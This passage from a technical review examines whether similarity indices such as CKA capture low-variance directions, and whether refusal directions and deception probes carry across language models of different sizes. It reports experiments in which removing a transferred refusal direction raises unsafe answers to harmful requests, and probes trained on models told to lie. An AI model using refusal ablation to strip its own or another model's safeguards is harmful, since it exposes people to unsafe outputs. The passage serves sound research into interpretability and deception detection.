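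On the toy film reviews, this measure does worse than CKA. With $k = 1$, the nearest neighbour of the long favourable review is the long hostile one in both A and C, and the two short reviews are also each other's nearest neighbours. A and C therefore score 1, even though C no longer encodes the verdict. In B, the nearest neighbour of the long favourable review is the short favourable one, and A and B score 0 despite B having lost no information.

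Neighbour-based measures work better with more inputs. Suppose there are 400 reviews, with every combination of length, verdict and actor equally common. Network A sorts them into four tight clusters of 100 by length and verdict, and C sorts them by length and actor. With $k = 99$, each review's neighbours are the rest of its cluster. Compared with A, a second seed of A with the same clusters scores 1, and C scores 0.33. The low score clearly shows the loss of the verdict, and it would be the same if the verdict had a thousandth of the variance, provided the gap between clusters stayed wider than the scatter inside them. This is the advantage of neighbour-based measures over all the weightings above.

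Measures that compare near neighbours are noisy when $k$, the number of neighbours, is too small. If the scatter inside the clusters is random, then with $k = 10$ the second seed scores about 0.05 and C about 0.03, because the measure is mostly comparing one random scatter with another. Islam and colleagues found that results depended strongly on $k$ in a test with 500 points on five concentric rings that merged one at a time. Ordinary CKA and SVCCA failed to track the merging, and a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours ranked the stages correctly only when $k$ was small. Their own measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), which also adjusts for how far away each point's neighbours are, worked at every $k$ they tried.

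Neighbour-based measures also take an average, but over inputs rather than directions. If one in a thousand comparison inputs triggers a behaviour, losing that behaviour mainly changes the neighbours of that one input, so the average changes by roughly a thousandth.

### The ReSi benchmark

These examples show what each measure could do. The broadest evidence of what they do on trained networks comes from ReSi, which Klabunde, Wald and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025. It applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

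Two of the tests use the predictions of models that differ only in their training seed. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs that differ more in accuracy, or more in their individual outputs. Three tests use groups of models that the team trained differently, by varying the amount of random labels, adding artificial clues to the input that gave away the label ("shortcuts"), or varying the amount of augmentation (altered training inputs). Models from the same group should look more alike than models from different groups. In the last test, layers of one network should look less alike the further apart they are.

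No measure did well throughout. The table gives the order of some of the measures by median rank across all tests, out of 24.

| Measure | Language | Images | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Distance correlation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| SVCCA | 8 | 22 | 19 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| PWCCA | 17 | 16 | 22 |

Klabunde and colleagues stress that CKA's ranking varies widely by domain, and they recommend choosing a measure to suit the task. Distance correlation, which few people use to compare networks, performed most consistently across domains. It is closely related to CKA, and if it were computed from squared distances between inputs, it would equal linear CKA up to a final square root. It uses unsquared distances, so a few very distant inputs have less influence. This may partly explain its consistency, though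 the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

Median ranks hide a lot of variation between tests. These are the scores for BERT on the film-review dataset SST-2:

| Test | CKA | Distance correlation | Procrustes | Jaccard | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
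| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

(The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The others are areas under a precision-recall curve, with 1 for perfect separation of the groups.)

PWCCA ordered layers perfectly but did worse than chance at predicting differences in output. The small sample probably explains some of that failure. The validation set of SST-2 has 872 sentences and BERT has 768 neurons, so at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations between any two models must equal 1, which leaves little room for PWCCA to detect differences between them.

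Scaling also mattered. ReSi includes Procrustes distance with and without dividing each activation matrix by its norm. On the random-label test for BERT, the unnormalized version scored 0.86, while the usual normalized version scored 0.49. The overall size of the activations, which CKA also ignores, apparently helped to show which models had memorized random labels.

CKA's first place in language doesn't settle the worry about refusal, because none of the six tests removes a small direction or changes a rare behaviour. The shortcut test comes closest, since it involves models that rely on different features, and on BERT the neighbour-based measures beat CKA at it by a wide margin. But the team gave the test inputs random shortcuts, so a model that relies on shortcuts gets a large share of those inputs wrong. The benchmark also compares only classifiers, mostly at their last hidden layer.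 The ranking seems fairly robust, since in the rerun by Islam and colleagues CKA also came first on language and a neighbour-based measure again came first on images.

### Testing one dimension at a time

If averaging over a whole layer is the problem, one can take the layer apart before testing anything. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Matrix Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, do this with a method they call similarity-based representation factorization (SRF). It starts from a table $S$ of similarities between inputs and looks for a smaller table $W$, with no negative entries, such that

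$$S \approx WW^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension, and each entry in the column is how strongly an input has that dimension. When the similarities come from people's judgments of objects, typical large dimensions are "food-related" and "animal-related", and small ones include "fluffy/soft" and "orange".

RSA, a relative of CKA from neuroscience, tests a hypothesis about one property by building the table of similarities that the property alone would produce and correlating it with the full table. This works poorly for low-variance dimensions. If the dimensions are centred and uncorrelated, the correlation for dimension $k$ is $L_k/\sqrt{N}$, whose square is the $L_k^2/N$ that determines CKA after a deletion. For the 1% component of the four-component layer, the correlation is 0.016, which is smaller than the roughly 0.03 that chance alone produces with 50 inputs.

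Mahner and colleagues compared RSA and SRF on simulated data. In each of 1,000 repeats, they drew 50 objects and five dimensions from an existing set based on human judgments, computed the similarity table and added noise. For RSA, they tested each true dimension against the full table. For SRF, they first factorized the table, then tested each true dimension against the recovered dimension that matched it best, taking care not to choose the match and test it on the same object. Both methods used permutation tests at a significance level of 0.05, corrected for the number of tests. Power was the fraction of true dimensions that were significant.

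At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.0, RSA's power dropped sharply for low-variance dimensions, while SRF's stayed high across the range. Mahner and colleagues plot these results with 95% confidence intervals but don't state percentages. Their methods define the ratio as signal variance over *total* variance. If that definition applies here, 1.0 means no added noise, and RSA's power dropped only because the high-variance dimensions masked the low-variance ones.

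The conditions favoured SRF in some ways. It was given the true number of dimensions, which nobody knows for a language model. It was also compared with a fairly basic form of RSA. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) found that RSA approaches the best possible power only if the analysis allows for the unequal variances of the estimated distances and the dependencies between them, which a plain correlation doesn't do.

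SRF also chooses $W$ to minimize the squared error in the similarity table, and a small dimension contributes to that error in proportion to its variance squared. When SRF has to estimate the number of dimensions, it could therefore omit the small one with almost no increase in error. On 1,854 images processed by CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, it selected 40 dimensions that explained 88% of the variation in similarity. A small but important dimension could easily be in the other 12%. The simulation is therefore good evidence for testing dimensions separately once they have been isolated, but weaker evidence that factorization will isolate the one that matters. SRF learns each network's dimensions independently, so they must still be matched across networks afterwards.

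### A general index or a targeted test

Someone who already has a direction in mind can skip the factorization and test how well a linear function of one network's activations predicts the inputs' coordinates along that direction in the other network, using held-out inputs. In the toy example, B's activations predict A's verdict perfectly and C's don't predict it at all, so this test reverses CKA's ranking. With enough inputs to fit the function, the result doesn't depend on whether the layer has two directions or 4,096, because the test doesn't average over the others.

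But the test covers only the direction the researcher chose. Running it on all 4,096 directions wouldn't give a general method. At a significance level of 5%, about 205 tests would find a difference by chance even if there were none. Between separately trained networks, far more would find differences that are real but harmless, like the 490 noise directions. Identifying the differences that matter requires evidence about behaviour, such as what the model does when each direction is deleted, and the researcher again has to choose which inputs to test.

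The main advantage of a general index is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Nobody needed a hypothesis to notice that mid-training had reduced Nemotron-H's CKA to 0.41 at one layer. A low score is a reason to look further, though the change may turn out to be harmless. A high score from any of these indices is much weaker evidence, because it is compatible with the loss of almost any single direction. For a property that researchers can name, such as refusal, it makes more sense to test for it directly, by comparing harmful and harmless requests separately or by applying one model's probe to the other model. Both the index and the targeted tests would miss a low-variance difference that nobody has thought to look for.

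## Comparisons between small and large models

A model with 2 billion parameters and one with 70 billion can have a CKA of 0.95 even if a refusal direction in the first has no counterpart in the second that works the same way.

Small and large models have different neurons and usually different widths, so a comparison has to define what counts as a direction's counterpart in the other model. Most studies use a cross-model map, a function fitted to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same inputs. A direction carries over if the map turns it into one that reads out the same property, or controls the same behaviour, in the other model.

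Whether that happens can have little to do with CKA. In toy network A from "What a similarity index compares", the difference-in-means direction for the verdict is (0, 2). The best linear map from A to B divides length by three and triples the verdict, so it takes this direction to (0, 6), which is B's own difference in means. The best linear map from A to C takes it to (0, 0), because nothing in C correlates with the verdict. Yet CKA is only 0.22 between A and B, and 0.99 between A and C.

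A high score is still informative about a direction with enough variance, because a network with nothing that correlates with a component can't score above the value given by the deletion formula. In the four-component layer of "The mathematics of the blind spot", this ceiling is 0.87 for the component with 30% of the variance and 0.9999 for the one with 1%. A score of 0.95 therefore guarantees that the other network has something correlated with the 30% component, but guarantees nothing about the 1% component. Even for the 30% component, the correlation may be only partial, and the other network might not use the correlated direction.

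A low score doesn't refute the inference either. Stretching, as in network B, lowers CKA even though a linear map can undo it completely. CKA also falls when the dominant inputs differ between the models.

### Do models grow more alike?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge as they grow, which might suggest that their directions for refusal become similar too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested this convergence on 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 pictures with text. Small samples inflate the similarity scores of wide, deep models, so it compared each score with those obtained after shuffling which text went with which picture.

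The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on local neighbourhoods and that most of the apparent global convergence came from width and depth.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour agreement is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They built a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the inputs in each model into the shortest possible network, a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that both models share. This measure still rose with capability after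 the correction. When they also required the distances between linked or neighbouring inputs to be similar in both models, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. They argue that models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set, but agree much less on distances.

Neither result shows what happens to a single direction. Neighbour lists and spanning trees depend on total distances, and a low-variance direction contributes little to these unless the inputs form tight clusters along it. Both studies also compared language models with image or video models, so they are indirect evidence about how a small language model compares with a large one.

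Language models can be quite similar by these measures. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, compared 17 instruction-tuned models on ordinary questions. Halfway through the network, linear CKA averaged 0.84 over 136 pairs of models, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the questions. The average overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours was 0.37. CKA was slightly higher within model families (0.87) than across them (0.82). These figures suggest that the models share a good deal of structure, but the questions weren't chosen to trigger refusal.

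### Carrying refusal from one size to another

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions carry over between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map with a constant term between the models, using either general text or a mixture of text and chat logs. They computed a refusal direction in one model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, mapped it to the other model and used it to suppress refusal there. The mapped direction worked about as well as the target model's own, both from the small model to the large one and from the large to the small.

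The test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. An average over 15 yes-or-no ratings can have a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference. The main comparison also had no random direction as a control. This matters because Bello and colleagues' formula adds the map's constant to every carried direction, although the constant should cancel in a difference between two means. Carrying a random direction through the same map would have shown whether the constant alone affected refusal.

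Another of their arguments is weaker. They used a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features) to learn a dictionary of 16,384 features from each model, and found that one dictionary was approximately a linear function of the other. The error had a norm of about 114, much smaller than for random matrices. But features in such dictionaries usually have length 1. If these did, the target dictionary had a norm of 128, and fitting it with 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave an error of about 113, so the reported error is about what chance would produce. The random matrices could have had larger errors just because their entries were larger. The steering results don't depend on this argument.

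Armstrong and colleagues ran a much larger test with better controls. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a linear map for each of the 110 ordered pairs using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. For each refusal direction they transferred, they measured how often adding it made the target model refuse harmless prompts and how much removing it reduced refusals of harmful ones. They also transferred a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers.

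Recovery in the table is the carried direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target's own direction. The refusal columns cover ten targets for adding the direction and nine for removing it, because some models' own directions didn't work well enough to serve as a reference. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

| Inputs used to fit the map, or control | Adding refusal | Removing refusal | Accuracy gain on TruthfulQA |
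|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled prompts for the task | 102% | 82% | 98% |
| Ordinary questions and similar task prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 82% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Control: random source direction, carried by the first map | 0% | 2% | −3% |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −1% | −6% |

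For refusal, the task prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests, but 16 of each gave the same 102%. Removing refusal worked less well, apparently because the test removed the same direction from every layer, although that direction had been estimated at only one layer. When Armstrong and colleagues carried over a separate direction for each layer, recovery rose to 101% of what the target's own layer-by-layer directions achieved.

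When the map included task prompts, model size hardly affected the refusal results. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and one transferred from the 70B model to the 1B model had 96%. Across all pairs, the correlation between recovery and the size gap was only 0.05. Armstrong and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study by Agarwal, which reported that steering across architectures degrades in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. In Armstrong and colleagues' results, the two smallest target models recovered 97% and 102% of the native effect.

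Results varied much more with the map fitted on ordinary questions. Average recovery ranged from 12% when the target was Qwen2.5 7B to 81% when it was Gemma 2 2B, so testing only the Gemma model would have been badly misleading about the Qwen one.

On ARC, a set of school science questions, larger source models did give better directions for correct answers, even with task prompts in the map. The correlation between recovery and the ratio of source size to target size was 0.68. Every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%, while the two smallest ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target. The directions from those two models worked poorly even in the models they came from. In Llama 3.2 1B, using the model's own correctness direction gave the right answer 34% of the time, compared with 37% without it. A small model can't supply a useful direction for something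 it can't do, which may be a serious problem for deception if the worrying kinds require abilities that only large models have.

The depth at which a direction affects behaviour can also change with model size. Adding the model's own refusal direction halfway through Qwen2.5 7B could make it refuse every harmless prompt. In Qwen2.5 72B, the same intervention had no effect at half depth, whatever its strength, but produced refusal every time at three-quarters depth. A researcher comparing the two models at half depth could therefore find a high CKA even though adding the direction there can cause refusal only in the smaller model.

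### Why the map's inputs matter

Armstrong and colleagues explain the jump from 54% to 102% mathematically. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' centred activations on the inputs used to fit the map. Ridge regression gives the map

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the inputs' squared coordinates along the source's $i$-th principal component, which is its variance times the number of inputs. The map multiplies the part of a direction that lies along this component by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ before converting it to the target's activation space. This is the same kind of weighting that GULP applies, as described in "Whether other measures do better". Components with little variation on the chosen inputs shrink towards zero.

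Armstrong and colleagues call the fraction of a direction's length that survives the shrinking its coverage, $c$. Suppose the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, plus noise. Then the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the direction. Average coverage for refusal was 0.88 with ordinary questions, 0.97 after adding 16 prompts of each kind, and 0.995 after adding all 512. In the best case, $\kappa = 1$, these values limit the angle to at most 28°, 14° and 6°. A larger $\kappa$ weakens these limits, and a large enough one makes them useless. On average, refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%.

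Variance on the chosen inputs therefore affects cross-model maps as well as CKA, but a map can capture a direction with far less variance than the direction would need to affect CKA noticeably. Suppose 16 of 5,432 inputs are harmful and lie a distance $d$ from the rest along the refusal direction, with no other variation along it. The sum of squared coordinates is then about $16d^2$, which may be much larger than $\lambda$, but the variance is only about $0.003d^2$. If $d^2$ were half the layer's total variance, the refusal direction would have about 0.15% of the variance, and replacing it with noise would lower CKA by about 0.00002 in a layer with a participation ratio of 10. A handful of harmful prompts could therefore be enough for the map to carry refusal across while barely changing CKA.

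### Finding a direction or building it

Armstrong and colleagues interpret the 102% recovery as evidence that the mechanism for refusal corresponds across models. However, a flexible map can construct the target's direction from the examples used to fit it. In the extreme case, a researcher could fit a map to just two pairs of averages, sending the small model's mean on harmful prompts to the large model's, and doing the same for harmless prompts. This map would carry the small model's refusal direction exactly to the large model's, however little else the models had in common.

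Adding harmful and harmless prompts to the ordinary questions moves the real map towards that extreme. The prompts don't need labels, because the difference between the groups is already in the target's activations. In another test, Armstrong and colleagues skipped the source model and took the first principal component of the target's activations on 16 prompts of each kind. They used the categories only to choose the component's sign. That component alone recovered 92% of the native effect.

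The 54% recovered with the map trained on ordinary questions is better evidence of a deeper correspondence, even though it is the lower figure. None of that map's training prompts were chosen to be harmful, so it had to be based on relationships that also hold on ordinary inputs. Random source directions gave a near-zero result, so the map does not simply send everything towards refusal.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) used a stricter map, limited to a rotation or reflection, to transfer a probe for harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba 7B. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which passes information along a text through a running state instead of the attention that Transformers use. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out prompts. It did equally well on pairs matched for wording and length, where a probe using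 only surface features scored 0.54.

A rotation preserves the angles and relative lengths among all directions, so it can't fit each one separately. But some rotation can turn any single direction into any other, so Bosco and Srinivasan overstate the constraint when they argue that a rotation has no freedom to construct a direction. They also fitted their rotation on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and the contrast between the two groups may well have been one of the largest components. The best rotation would align such a component almost automatically.

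Their tests on held-out categories are more convincing. When they left out the hardest category of prompts, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 on it and the carried probe scored 0.75. Across eight categories, the two probes' scores correlated at 0.99. A map that matched only the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts would be unlikely to reproduce the target's difficulty with particular categories, unless those categories are hard for every model.

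They also fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, and the transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.33. But if the mismatching paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it would have destroyed the contrast between the two groups as well as the match between individual prompts. A more informative control would shuffle prompts only within each group. If the probe still transferred, that would show that fitting the rotation requires matching only the groups, not individual prompts.

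To test whether the carried direction affected behaviour, Bosco and Srinivasan removed it from Falcon-Mamba. The share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing the model's own direction raised it to 41.5%, while removing a random direction left it at 9.0%. The gap between the carried and random directions was smaller in RWKV-6, a recurrent model. Removing the carried direction raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction produced more than half of that increase, raising the share to 32.3%.

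Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Syed transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much as the transferred one. A steering result without a random control is therefore weak evidence that the transferred direction has any specific role. The control should have the same magnitude as the transferred direction, because a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a model.

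Bosco and Srinivasan mostly compared models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their study tests differences in architecture rather than size. Extending it to models of different widths would require generalizing rotation to a map that places the smaller activation space inside the larger one without stretching it. That test would be valuable because such a map has much less freedom than the regressions used by Bello, Armstrong and their colleagues.

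### Deception probes across families

Deception is harder to test than refusal because researchers usually have to instruct a model to lie, which changes the prompt. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on honest and deceptive answers to 24 factual questions in Qwen2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). To compare the models without fitting a map between them, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. These similarities resemble part of the table of inner products that CKA uses, but a trained probe can put more weight on the small differences that separate lies from honest answers.

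Probes trained on one model and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. When the training lies came from a role-playing prompt and the test lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, the mean across different models fell to 0.821. This suggests that the probes detected something more general than one particular wording.

Length was still a problem, since honest prompts averaged about 43 tokens in one measurement and deceptive ones about 73. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The Qwen probe's AUROC on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means it ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma found that Phi-3 responded unusually strongly to the padding and left open whether length or the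 padding itself was responsible.

The cross-family result is therefore fairly good for one pair of models and unresolved for the third model, and it covers only a narrow range of sizes. A direction can also be readable in several models without causing the behaviour in any of them, and the deception direction did not control behaviour in Qwen. Adding it to honest runs produced incoherent text or uncertainty instead of plausible lies, and subtracting it from deceptive runs restored the truth in none of eight cases.

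### One kind of deception to another

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied four Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It trained probes on three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, deception while playing a character, and statements that contradict the model's own estimated beliefs. Probes tested on the same kind of deception they were trained on had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at every model size. They performed much worse when tested on another kind.

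| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Role-play → false answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| False answers → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| False answers → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Contradicted beliefs → false answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
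| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Mean of the six | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.418 |

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The top row clearly fits this conclusion, but the mean rises slightly up to 12B and drops only at 27B. This pattern is weak evidence for a trend because it comes from only four models in one family.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a probe separates the two groups but ranks them the wrong way round, whereas an unrelated direction should score near 0.5. At 27B, the role-play probe scored 0.222 on contradicted beliefs, so reversing its output would give 0.778, almost as good as the 0.797 at 1B. Someone using the probe as a lie detector without reversing it would do worse than chance.

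These tests show that even a perfect map between the models might not preserve how well a probe generalizes. If a map turned the 4B role-play probe into the 27B model's own role-play probe, the result would detect role-play deception very well, but its AUROC on contradicted beliefs would drop from 0.854 in the 4B model to 0.222 in the 27B model. The tests don't show that the 27B model lacks a counterpart to the 4B model's role-play direction, because they measure transfer between kinds of deception within each model, and Kumar did not carry any probe from one model to another.

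Some of the differences may reflect the prompts. In the false-answer data, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were actually correct, because the model had failed to lie when told to. At both 4B and 27B, the probe detected these as well as it detected real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. It may have detected only the instruction to deceive. Directions that represent different instructions could easily align in one model and point in opposite directions in another without any change in how the models represent deception.

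Kumar's work on style also suggests caution about the effect of size. Probes trained on ordinary examples did no better than chance in the 27B model when the answers imitated a pirate, an academic or some other voice, and larger models appeared more vulnerable. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the probes averaged 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B on four styles they hadn't been trained on, so the apparent effect of size came from narrow training data. Training probes on a similarly broad mixture of deceptive prompts might help them transfer between kinds of deception.

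In Kumar's tests, a probe restricted to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80 on false answers, one using the top ten components scored at least 0.977, and an ordinary linear probe scored at least 0.998. The useful direction was therefore not the one with the most variance in any of the four models. Since ten components were nearly enough, it probably wasn't among the lowest-variance directions either, at least when half the examples were deceptive. Kumar takes the gap between the first two probes as evidence against a single deception direction, but an ordinary linear probe is itself a single direction.

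### CKA and refusal in the same models

None of these studies reports whether individual pairs of small and large models with higher CKA also share more of a safety-relevant direction. Armstrong and colleagues come closest, since they measured both CKA and the transfer of refusal directions. But they report CKA only as averages over 17 models, while their transfer test used 11. They also measured CKA on plain question-and-answer text and refusal on prompts in chat format, so the two results don't describe the same activations.

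Averages within and across model families suggest that any link between CKA and refusal recovery is weak. CKA was 0.87 within families and 0.82 across them. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, refusal recovery was 58% within families (confidence interval 30% to 88%) and 53% across them (35% to 67%). Once the fitting data included harmful and harmless prompts, recovery was 102% both within and across families.

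A different overall score did help predict which refusal directions would carry over. Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations on ordinary prompts with the map's predictions and measured how much the target's next-word probabilities changed. Among sources for the same target, smaller changes were associated with better refusal recovery (correlation −0.46). Choosing the source with the smallest change raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best source in hindsight would have given 80%. Unlike CKA, this score depends on what the rest of the target network does with the activations, so it can detect a low-variance error that disrupts the output. It still misses much of what determines whether refusal carries over, perhaps because it was computed on ordinary questions.

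A direct test of CKA would need little more than the data from this study. For each of the 100 refusal pairs, a researcher could compute CKA on chat-formatted prompts at the layers used for steering, once with ordinary questions and once with a balanced mixture of harmful and harmless requests. They could then check whether either score predicts recovery with the map fitted on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5 7B would be the most interesting target, because average recovery there was only 12%. If its CKA with the other models were as high as usual, the score would clearly have missed a difference in how refusal carries over.
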